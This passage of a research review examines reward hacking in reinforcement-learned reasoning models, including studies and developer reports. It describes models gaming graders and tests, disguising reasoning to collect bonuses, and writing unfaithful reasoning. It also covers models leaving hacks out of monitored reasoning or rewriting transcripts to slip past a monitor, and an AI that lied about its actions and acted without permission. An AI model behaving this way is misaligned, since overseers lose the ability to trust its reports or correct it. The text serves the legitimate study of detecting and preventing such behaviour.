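Either the result was due to chance or reasoning made the word easier to reinforce. A plan to sound warm and emphatic, for example, could make "absolutely" more likely in many different responses, and training could reinforce that plan instead of adjusting the word separately in each context. This is still a limited kind of planning, because the policy could not work out in advance that the word earned a bonus, and training could only strengthen plans that happened to come before the word.

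Researchers could separate the explanations by training both policies to use the word in, for example, 10% of their responses, spread over the same prompts, before starting reinforcement learning. Neither policy would then need to discover the flaw. If the reasoning policy's lead disappeared, discovery would be the likely cause of the lead. If the lead persisted over several repeats, reasoning would have to contribute to it after the flaw was found.

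A second test would show whether that contribution is in the plans. Researchers could take the reasoning policy at step 40, when it used the word 15% of the time, and have it write responses using the warm-start model's reasoning instead of its own. If the share fell towards 1%, the policy's use of the word would depend on the content of the new plans. If it stayed near 15%, training would have changed how the policy writes responses regardless of the plan.

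*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a method that cuts a model's reasoning short at several lengths, forces an answer each time, and measures the average reward. A model that copies an answer from somewhere such as the problem's ID number needs very little of its reasoning to earn full reward, while one that solves the problem needs much more. Reward should rise later when a model plans a complicated exploit than when it takes a simple shortcut. However, the method was designed to detect hacks, and an early rise in reward would not show how the policy learned the shortcut.

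### Flaws that the model can see

A model has more information to plan with when the prompt reveals how the grader works. In *Countdown-Code*, the model can read the test file and reason about how to get around it within a single attempt. But when Khalifa and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on eight instruction-tuned models without the fine-tuning examples, only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at solving the puzzles.

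*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with flawed checkers. The problems cover 26 types of exploit, and their descriptions contain hints that make each exploit possible to deduce. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

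The team then fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, gpt-oss-20b succeeded about 25% of the time and Qwen3-32B under 5%. So a model that can find exploits may still rarely try to use them unless told to.

Neither coding study compared a reasoning policy with a matched policy that answers directly. Comparisons of released models come closer, though these models differ in much more than reasoning. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with files and software tools, and logged actions such as reading the grader's data or editing its code. DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. In one case, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions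 and saw that it never loaded the trained model. It then submitted invented performance figures with an empty model file.

Both models come from the same pretrained network, but DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The gap therefore combines the effects of reasoning, the training method and the training tasks. Thaman also reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 within single families of tasks. Each family is described as having 60 steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, and the small rates are best treated as approximate.

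Changing the environment to restrict file access, protect the grader and check intermediate steps cut the average exploit rate across the 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of task success. Much of the reward hacking evidently depends on the opportunities a model gets as well as on how it was trained.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Their eight settings include a data-entry job in which one article to be summarised is missing and the grader checks only the format. A model games this setting if it makes up a summary without saying that the article is missing.

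The rate of gaming was higher after training in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of this increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models often made too little progress in the harder settings to be able to cheat.

The OLMo 3 pair had the smallest increase, 32%. Both of its models reason before answering, since the first had already learned to imitate reasoning from other models. The later training, which combined DPO and reinforcement learning, therefore increased gaming even though the policy reasoned throughout. The other three pairs start from a model that does not reason, and their increases were at least 56%. These pairs also differ from the OLMo 3 pair in their base models and training data, so reasoning may not explain their larger increases.

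### Switching reasoning on and off after training

Varying how much a trained model reasons leaves its parameters unchanged, so differences in training can't explain changes in its behaviour. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, more reasoning should lead models to reconsider exploiting flaws if they do so by habit and reason in broadly acceptable ways, but it should increase exploits if these need deliberate work.

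More reasoning increased reward hacking in some comparisons and reduced it in others. All six models tested at low and high reasoning effort hacked more at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. But the two Claude models, which could also run without reasoning, had their highest or joint-highest rates in that mode. Models may have avoided some habitual exploits with a little reasoning and found others with a lot. The direction of the effect also varied by task. With more reasoning, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales to reach a sales quota, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more.

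These comparisons do not show how a model would have learned to respond to a reward if it had reasoned less during training. As with Qwen3, a model trained to reason may not be a good substitute for one trained to answer directly.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary instructions mixed with different shares of reward-hacking examples. They trained a classifier to distinguish the internal activations of a model trained only on hacks from those of a model trained on none. They then applied it to the models trained on mixtures, with and without prompting them to reason first.

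When 5% or 10% of the training examples showed hacking, reasoning raised the average hacking signal in Llama and Falcon. In Qwen, the signal rose less or fell. The effect faded at 50% and 90%, where the signal was already high for direct answers, and it did not appear in models trained without hacking examples. In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end.

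Wilhelm and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Their method also used different text in the two conditions, averaging over the reasoning when there was any and over the answer otherwise. A classifier might give higher scores to plans than to answers for reasons unrelated to hacking, although the low scores in the control models make that less likely. A stronger internal signal also does not mean that the final responses contained more hacks. A fairer comparison would score the final response in both conditions.

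### Reasoning inside the direct response

Hybrid models can use their two modes to exploit a reward. To save computation, some developers train a model to choose its own mode and reward a correct direct answer more than one reached in reasoning mode. The software treats an output as direct if the reasoning block is empty, so the model can close the block immediately, reason at length in the response, and receive the higher reward.

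One such reward gives 2 points for a correct direct answer and −1 for a wrong one, compared with 1 and 0 in reasoning mode. For example, if a model is right 42% of the time without reasoning and 90% of the time with it, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answers directly | $2\times0.42-0.58=0.26$ |
| Reasons in the block | $0.90$ |
| Leaves the block empty and reasons in the response | $2\times0.90-0.10=1.70$ |

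Disguised reasoning earns more reward than open reasoning whenever reasoning is right more than half the time, because it gets both the accuracy of reasoning and the bonus for answering without it.

In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour in AutoThink, an earlier method with such a reward. After its first stage of training, AutoThink's direct responses to the 2024 AIME problems averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as the 11,976 in its reasoning mode. Some included expressions such as "wait" and even a second marker closing the reasoning block, much as Qwen3's direct mode did in the experiments with exaggerated weight changes.

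Several methods try to stop models from reasoning inside direct responses. AdaptThink sets the same token limit for direct responses to every question. A single limit is either too low for genuine direct answers to hard questions or high enough to allow hidden reasoning on easy ones. Thinkless first uses supervised training to fix the form of each mode. This keeps direct responses short, but it required about 2 million examples, roughly 50 times as many as the reinforcement learning.

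Thinking-Based Non-Thinking, the method of Gan and colleagues, sets a separate token limit on direct responses for each question. The limit is twice the average length of the final responses in the group's reasoning-mode outputs, so an average of 450 tokens gives a limit of 900. A direct response above the limit gets a reward of −2 even if it is correct. When no output in the group uses reasoning mode, the limit is 1,000 tokens.

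A model could raise the limit by padding its final responses in reasoning mode, but GRPO gives it little incentive to do so because the padded responses would not themselves receive a higher reward.

Gan and colleagues compared the methods on five mathematics benchmarks. All of them started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Protection | Tokens per direct response | Share of direct responses, by benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens per response, both modes |
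|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 0% | 37.0% | 12,736 |
| AutoThink, first stage | none | 5,876 | 17–58% | 34.5% | 8,140 |
| AdaptThink, default setting | same limit for all questions | 2,281 | 37–85% | 36.1% | 5,104 |
| Thinkless | supervised training | 402 | 0–5% | 36.1% | 8,373 |
| Thinking-Based Non-Thinking | limit for each question | 837 | 1–29% | 41.0% | 5,893 |

Thinkless had the shortest direct responses but hardly ever used direct mode. Gan and colleagues' method had the best accuracy and used less than half as many tokens as the starting model. On the hardest problems, though, little of that saving came from answering directly. On AIME 2024, the model chose direct mode only 1.7% of the time, and its reasoning-mode outputs shrank from about 16,900 tokens to 8,600. The 16,000-token training limit may have contributed to these shorter outputs.

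The researchers also removed the per-question limit and its penalty to see whether the behaviour would return. They counted direct responses with words typical of reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively", on three of the benchmarks:

| Training step | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

The limit clearly suppresses long reasoning in direct mode. The word count could miss brief reasoning that avoids these expressions, but a response within the limit still achieves the saving that the bonus was meant to encourage.

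It is harder to say how much of the 94.2% comes from the bonus. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen3's direct mode drifted towards reasoning when the reward depended only on correct answers. The ablation had no run that rewarded both modes equally, so it can't show how much the bonus adds to that drift.

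## Experiments on what the reasoning says after training

### Honest answers, suspect reasoning

Fine-tuning can make a model exploit faulty tests more often even when none of the answers it learns from do so. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* shows this with GPT-4o-mini and simple programming problems. Each prompt includes several tests, one of which is wrong, such as a test that expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, the model must add a special case that returns the wrong answer for that input, which the researchers counted as a hack.

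The researchers first instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case, and it hacked in 28% of its outputs. They then sampled ten outputs per problem, selected those without a hack, used another language model to filter out any remaining hacks, and checked the results by hand. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning and a program without a hack.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways, either keeping the instruction to pass the tests in the prompt or removing it. On new problems of the same kind, keeping the instruction reduced hacking, as one would expect from training on honest programs. Removing it increased hacking significantly, to nearly the level produced by training on hacks alone with the instruction kept. (That comparison makes the increase look more dramatic than it is, because a model trained on hacks next to an instruction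 to hack may learn to do so only when told.)

The researchers attribute the increase to the reasoning they retained. According to a language-model judge, 50% of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In the example above, the model considered working around the faulty tests before deciding to write a correct program. Such thoughts are a natural response to the instruction, but training with the instruction removed teaches the model to have them unprompted. After training, the cases where they lead to a hack are no longer filtered out.

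Some made-up numbers show how this can outweigh the honest answers. Suppose a model plans around the tests in 10% of its outputs, and hacks in half of those and 2% of the rest, for an overall hacking rate of 6.8%. Training on the filtered examples raises the share of such plans to 32% but halves both hacking rates, to 25% and 1%, so the overall rate rises to 8.7%. If the model had planned around the tests in 60% of its outputs before training and ended with the same rates, its overall hacking rate would have fallen from 30.8% to 8.7%.

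The results for other models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's examples without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, removing the instruction still led to more hacking than keeping it. Because the effect appears in models other than GPT-4o-mini, it is unlikely to come entirely from *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Subliminal learning usually requires that the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it share a base model.

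The experiment had no run trained on the programs without the reasoning, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. It also used supervised fine-tuning. Imitating only the accepted outputs is equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for those outputs, 0 for the others and no baseline, but ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model on the same prompts it answered, while this experiment changed the prompts before training. The researchers say that such a change is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The results come from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

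*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up, reversed the change of prompt and found the opposite effect. Using more permissive prompts for the update than for sampling reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, including writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work more generally.

### Leftover reasoning in the loan experiment

Reasoning may also survive training even when it has little effect on the answer. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) argues that this is common. Its main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), in which Arditi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct to recommend approving or rejecting loan applications. They rewarded the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, a rule that the prompt did not reveal.

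Trained with GRPO, the model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason in its reasoning. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of outputs, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only while restating the application. Training instead changed how it judged everything else. Given two applications identical apart from nationality, each with expenses $1,090 above income, the model called the deficit a minor concern for the Canadian and a possible sign of financial strain for the American.

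The essay explains this through chance correlations with reward. Early in training, the model sometimes approves a Canadian after reasoning about, say, a stable job. The reward reinforces both the approval and the reasoning, though the job did not affect the reward. Meanwhile, the network learns to base its recommendation on nationality without writing that down. Once it can do this reliably, neither stating the rule nor deleting the irrelevant text increases the reward. All reasoning then has the same average reward $R(x,z)$, so its expected advantage is zero.

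Arditi tested this by forcing the trained model to give its recommendation immediately. The model followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that did not ask for reasoning. Arditi concludes that the reasoning is mostly vestigial and attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion seems too strong. Half of the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score 50%, and the model kept only 48% to 63% of its improvement over guessing. The format may explain some of the loss, but this test can't show how much.

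The original study contains evidence against the essay's conclusion. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 outputs whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning, and had the model choose again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. When the model could add to the reasoning before choosing, 75% stayed the same. If the reasoning had no effect on the recommendations, nearly all of them should have changed.

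These results are compatible because a model that can answer without reasoning may still use reasoning that is already there. The nationality may influence the model from the start, so that it writes reasoning that favours the rewarded recommendation and then bases its recommendation on that text. One reader of the study proposed this account and pointed out that training gave the model no incentive to disregard its reasoning, since the reasoning and the recommendation always agreed. On this account, the stated reasons are misleading but the recommendation still depends on the text, so much of the reasoning is not "vestigial".

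Critics of the essay also objected that its examples either tested models outside their training conditions or came from training that did not reward outcomes alone. They expected a length penalty to remove most useless text, and the essay accepts that it probably would. Useless reasoning can disappear even without an explicit penalty, as it did when Qi and colleagues trained a model to choose between existing solutions.

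#### Which reasons training strengthens

Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. Before training, they measured the correlation between using the relevant attribute in the reasoning and answering correctly. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often when this correlation was positive and less often when it was negative. Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts this for any two kinds of reasoning with different success rates.

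For example, the obvious argument that applicants with positive net income can afford the loan is rewarded if the rule is to approve them, but leads to the wrong recommendation if the rule is to reject them. But the changes were modest. By the end of training, the rule determined nearly every recommendation, yet the reasoning still cited most attributes fairly rarely, even when the rule depended on them.

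The measured rates probably overstate how faithful the reasoning was. Under the rule that approves loans only when net income is negative, the model described a $90 surplus as too small to support a loan and a $940 deficit as insignificant. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted both explanations as using net income, although neither revealed the rule. It assessed each output separately, so it could not detect the inconsistency. The starting model may also have tended to avoid citing nationality or gender because its developers had trained it as a chat assistant.

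Larger models also leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Rewarding outcomes in training increased these mentions only slightly.

### A KL penalty acts as a reward on reasoning

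The loan experiment also applied a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, to both the reasoning and the recommendation. In June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a preliminary study of how such a penalty affects a model that learns to hack.

AISI trained the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on programming problems so hard that it solved fewer than 2% of them. In the prompt, the researchers described flaws in the testing environment and asked the model not to exploit them, but the reward depended on passing the tests. They ran the training with three random seeds, with and without a KL penalty, and kept everything else the same. They used a language model as a judge to check for mismatches between reasoning and output, mainly hacks that the reasoning did not describe.

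The models learned to hack with and without the penalty, but those trained with it described their hacks less often in all three seeds. In Qwen2.5-32B, the mismatch rate was already high without the penalty and approached 100% with it.

For a reasoning token $z_t$, the penalty amounts to an extra reward of

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})}.$$

AISI used $\beta=0.02$, and the penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the training loss. It can still affect what the model writes when the main reward is the same either way. Suppose the original model would write a certain sentence about exploiting the tests once in a million attempts, and the trained model always writes it. The penalty for that sentence is $0.02\times\ln 10^6=0.28$. The reward for hacking can easily outweigh this if the model needs the sentence to find the hack. A model that can hack without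 the sentence avoids the penalty by leaving it out.

The second case was likely in this experiment because the prompt had already described the flaws. AISI also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on existing environments with known exploits, and found that they could almost always come up with the exploit without reasoning. This shows that the ability is common, but it doesn't show that the models would use it unasked.

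#### Comparison with the theoretical optimum

At the KL optimum derived earlier, training changes how often the model hacks but not how often its reasoning describes a given hack. AISI's result seems to conflict with this, possibly because the usual way of computing the KL penalty differs from the ideal one. This explanation is an inference that AISI did not test.

Suppose the original model states a plan to hack in 1% of its outputs and then hacks in half of those, while without a plan it hacks once in 1,000 outputs. About 83% of its hacks then follow a stated plan, and the ideal optimum would keep that share. The table gives the KL cost, before multiplying by $\beta$, of a policy that always hacks in one of these two ways:

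| What the policy does | Cost of the reasoning | Cost of the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the plan, then hacks | 4.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Hacks without stating a plan | 0.01 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Stating the plan reduces the total penalty because the original model is much more likely to write a hack after planning one. But GRPO computes the penalty separately for each token, and its gradient gives a reasoning token no credit for reducing the penalty on later tokens. The penalty therefore pushes the model away from stating the plan, even though omitting it raises the total. AISI describes its penalty as similar to GRPO's, so this could account for the result. Another possibility is that the original model, having been asked not to hack, seldom described the few hacks it did write.

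#### Changing where the penalty applies

Removing the penalty from the reasoning and keeping it only on the final code roughly halved the mismatch. The rest may remain because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the code, so penalizing the code can also change the reasoning.

AISI also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the judge found a mismatch, while a successful hack earned 4 points. The reasoning then described the hacks again. Because AISI used the same judge to apply the penalty and measure the result, the model may partly have learned to write reasoning that this judge would pass.

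Models whose reasoning described their hacks did worse on tests of misaligned behaviour in other settings. This was true both of models trained without a KL penalty and of those trained with the KL and mismatch penalties together. The KL penalty's limit on how much a model changes therefore probably does not fully explain why the less open models scored better. AISI suggests that a model that reasons openly about hacking may absorb the behaviour more deeply. If so, developers could face a trade-off between making hacks easy to spot in the reasoning and limiting their effect on the model's other behaviour.

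Designing training around this trade-off would be premature. The study used three fixed exploits that worked on every problem, and a harder exploit might require the model to reason about it. How often the effect occurs in commercial training also depends on whether developers use a KL penalty, and many don't disclose this.

### How early the reasoning earns the reward

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* uses the method described earlier of cutting reasoning short to compute a score called TRACE, which is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning kept. The score is close to 1 if the model can earn full reward from the start, and close to 0 if it earns nothing until the last step.

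The researchers tested TRACE on models that they had trained with deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics set-up, the correct answer appeared at the start of the problem, disguised as the problem's number. Changing that number revealed how the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was earning its reward:

| Training | Accuracy with the correct answer as the number | No number | Wrong answer as the number |
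|---|---|---|---|
| With the loophole | 75.2% | 19.6% | 1.3% |
| Without the loophole | 27.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |

The reasoning still looked like an attempt to solve the problem. When asked how many triangles formed by the corners of a cube have three unequal sides, the model calculated −20, said this was wrong, then answered 24, the number in the prompt. TRACE detected the shortcut because the model already answered 24 when given only a tenth of its reasoning.

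In this mathematics set-up, TRACE identified hacked answers with an F1 of 0.88 to 0.96 across four models, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning scored 0.52 to 0.76. With a similar loophole in programming tasks, TRACE's F1 was lower, at 0.59 to 0.65, but a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored only 0.05 to 0.16. Two simpler measures, the length of the reasoning and the KL divergence from the starting model, did not help because they changed in much the same way whether or not the model was learning to hack.

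A high score shows that the model didn't need the later reasoning to earn the reward. It doesn't show that the model cheated, because a model that knows the answer will also score highly. The method therefore compares each score with the starting model's average and treats anything higher as hacking. This works poorly if the starting model already exploits the loophole, or if the task is easy enough to solve without reasoning.

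The score can also miss a model's reliance on its reasoning. The loan model would score highly because it was right at least 73.6% of the time with no reasoning, but the switched-nationality test showed that the full reasoning, when present, usually determined its recommendation. Truncation measures what a model could do without the missing text, so researchers have to change the text to find out whether the model relies on it.

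TRACE also needs a way to compute the reward at every cut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement with ConfLens, which measures how strongly the model favours any one answer. After each reasoning step, ConfLens adds the words that introduce an answer and calculates the entropy of the model's predictions. Low entropy means the model has concentrated its probability on a few options, and when this happens early, it suggests that the model has chosen its answer before working it out.

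Confidence in the correct answer is simpler to measure, but it fails to detect shortcuts when the reward favours wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this measure on both kinds of loophole. They used AUROC, the chance that a random shortcut gets a higher score than a random honest solution. The AUROC was 0.947 when the prompt hid the correct answer in the problem's number. When the grader accepted any multiple of five as well as the correct answer, it fell to 0.100, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the model committed early to wrong answers.

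The comparison with TRACE, on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was mixed:

| Task and type of hint | TRACE, AUROC | ConfLens, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer attributed to a professor | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| Mathematics, answer hidden in the problem's number | 0.923 | 0.874 |
| Programming, answer attributed to a professor | 0.601 | 0.637 |
| Programming, answer placed in the prompt without comment | 0.708 | 0.774 |

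ConfLens was better in three of the four cases and took about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per output, compared with almost 4 seconds for TRACE. Both methods were weakest when the prompt attributed the answer to a professor. The researchers had not trained the model to use such hints, so that setting provides less evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

The labels in this test are imperfect too. Zhang and colleagues labelled an output a shortcut if the model answered correctly with the hint but not without it. An output that copied the hint on a problem the model could have solved anyway would be labelled honest, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real shortcuts.

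Zhang and colleagues also added the ConfLens result to the scores of existing reward models, which reduced the models' preference for shortcut answers. They did not train a policy on these scores. With such training, the reward would no longer be response-only, and the policy might learn to delay signs of confidence without doing any more of the work.

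## What developers report from their own training runs

Companies that train the largest models also have to decide whether to give their graders the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic say they avoid doing so, mainly because they want to be able to read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Both have disclosed training runs in which graders received it by mistake. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI graded parts of the reasoning on purpose, and it describes its rewards in more detail than the other two.

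### How DeepSeek-AI graded DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's two rewards, for right answers and proper format, had equal weight. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using a learned reward model on these tasks: policies tend to exploit such a model in large-scale training, and retraining it takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. The developers also left the content of the reasoning unconstrained, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

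The resulting model was strong at mathematics and programming but weak at writing, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-R1, which was meant to fix this, went through four stages:

1. Supervised training on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
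3. Supervised training on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with correct solutions, mostly sampled from the stage 2 model, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. Reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps on a mixture of tasks, with learned reward models in the last 400 steps.

The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

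$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

DeepSeek-AI added a reward for staying in the target language to the other rewards on every kind of task. It slightly lowered performance, which the developers accepted because people find the resulting reasoning easier to read. GRPO can amplify small differences in this reward, as it does with a small format reward. Suppose all 16 outputs for a prompt are right and 15 are entirely in the target language. If 5% of the words in the other output are foreign, that output gets an advantage of −3.75, the same as it would get if it were the only wrong answer. The language reward therefore has the most influence on problems the model already solves reliably.

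Altogether, the final stage used five kinds of reward:

| Reward | Tasks | What the grader scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mathematics, programming, logic | the answer or program |
| Format | all | the markers around the reasoning |
| Language | all | the words of the reasoning |
| Helpfulness model | general requests | the final response only |
| Safety model | safety prompts | the reasoning and the response |

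The developers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, judged each pair four times, and the developers kept only the pairs in which one response was clearly better. They also made sure preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. They trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

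DeepSeek-AI's helpfulness reward model scored only the final response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Its safety reward model scored both the reasoning and the response, so the policy could lose reward for harmful content that appeared only in the reasoning. This penalty makes sense if users will read the reasoning, but it also gives the policy an incentive to leave harmful content out of the reasoning even when that content still influences the response.

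The supervised data shaped the reasoning too. Before stage 3, the developers discarded samples whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore a poor example of a model trained with response-only rewards, although people often use it as one. For example, Chen and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints it used, but its developers had already graded and filtered its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a much better example of training with response-only rewards.

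#### What each stage changed

The scores after each stage show how little training on reasoning tasks did for chat:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score by almost 4. The large gains in chat came in stage 4, when the developers introduced the reward models.

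Part of the Arena-Hard gain may come from training on something close to the test, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, provide some independent support. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place there with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model in the style-adjusted ranking.

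DeepSeek-AI used the preference rewards for only 400 steps because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for 26 times as many steps. It also says that scaling up reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

### Reward hacking in large runs

Rule-based rewards also have loopholes. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini exploited them. The model received partly written software and had to make all the tests pass. Twice during training, it found a hack that worked in nearly all the environments, and the hacking rate rose sharply until staff fixed the bugs that allowed it.

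OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and outputs. The model often stated the hack openly in its reasoning, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". In one case, it wrote that it could make the software skip every test, then added the code to do so. A monitor that received the reasoning caught many more hacks than one that received only the actions, and missed almost none that the other caught.

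This comparison counts only hacks that at least one monitor caught, so it leaves out any that GPT-4o did not detect from either the reasoning or the actions. The results show that reading the reasoning was very useful, but not what share of all hacks the reasoning disclosed.

OpenAI then trained an agent and lowered its reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The agent cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor detected almost none of the remaining cheating. In one example, the agent reasoned about possible bugs and how the software should behave, then replaced a test's check with a command that does nothing.

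Evasion was fairly easy in this test because the monitor received the agent's reasoning without its actions. An agent could avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out of its reasoning, even if the cheating was obvious in the code. A monitor with access to both reasoning and actions would be harder to evade, though it might still miss cheating in more complicated code. The accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports anecdotally that agents found more complex and less detectable hacks as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning.

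#### Hacking at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports some reward hacking during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The company checks its training environments for loopholes beforehand, but acknowledges that it didn't catch every problem in time. It also runs a monitor during training, which it tested on a varied set of realistic hacks. The monitor flagged about 90% of these hacks often enough for them to count as severe problems.

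Some of the hacks it missed would be hard to recognise from the response alone. In one, the model did only the part of the task that the grader would check. In another, it gave a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them less noticeable. After a single rewrite, no hack fell below the threshold for a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's explanations between rounds, about 40% fell below it. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically difficult for the monitor because it does not train against the monitor. But the result suggests that such training might teach a model to hide its hacks.

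*Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Mythos Preview's system card, gives hacking rates on coding problems with no legitimate solution. Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time without a warning not to and 20.0% with one. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, hacked 45.0% and 37.5% of the time. All four figures are multiples of 2.5 points, as they would be if each came from 40 attempts. If so, the two models differ by only three attempts without the warning and seven with it. The models also differ in many ways besides how Anthropic graded their reasoning.

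New hacks still appeared despite lower rates on known tests. *Reward Hacking*, another page of the same summary, describes two from Mythos Preview's evaluations. When asked to speed up training code, the model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it.

Some serious problems do not involve hacking a test. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI has not linked this behaviour to a particular reward. However, a grader that receives only the final message could not check an agent's claims about what it did, so grading the response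 fairly may require a record of the agent's actions, even if it does not require the reasoning.

### Policies on graders and reasoning

After the 2025 experiments, OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on reasoning. It found that light pressure could make models more capable and better behaved, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when a model had started to leave its intentions out of its reasoning. It suggested that companies wanting to show users acceptable reasoning have a separate model summarise it or clean it up.

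OpenAI turned this advice into a more specific guideline in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the new guidelines for reinforcement learning say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning. They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the testing environment.

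These two recommendations partly conflict. A grader without access to the reasoning can penalise only the exploits it recognises in actions or responses, and OpenAI's comparison suggests it will miss many, which will still earn reward. A monitor with access to the reasoning can find some of these, but lowering the reward whenever it flags something would bring back the pressure that the guideline is meant to prevent.

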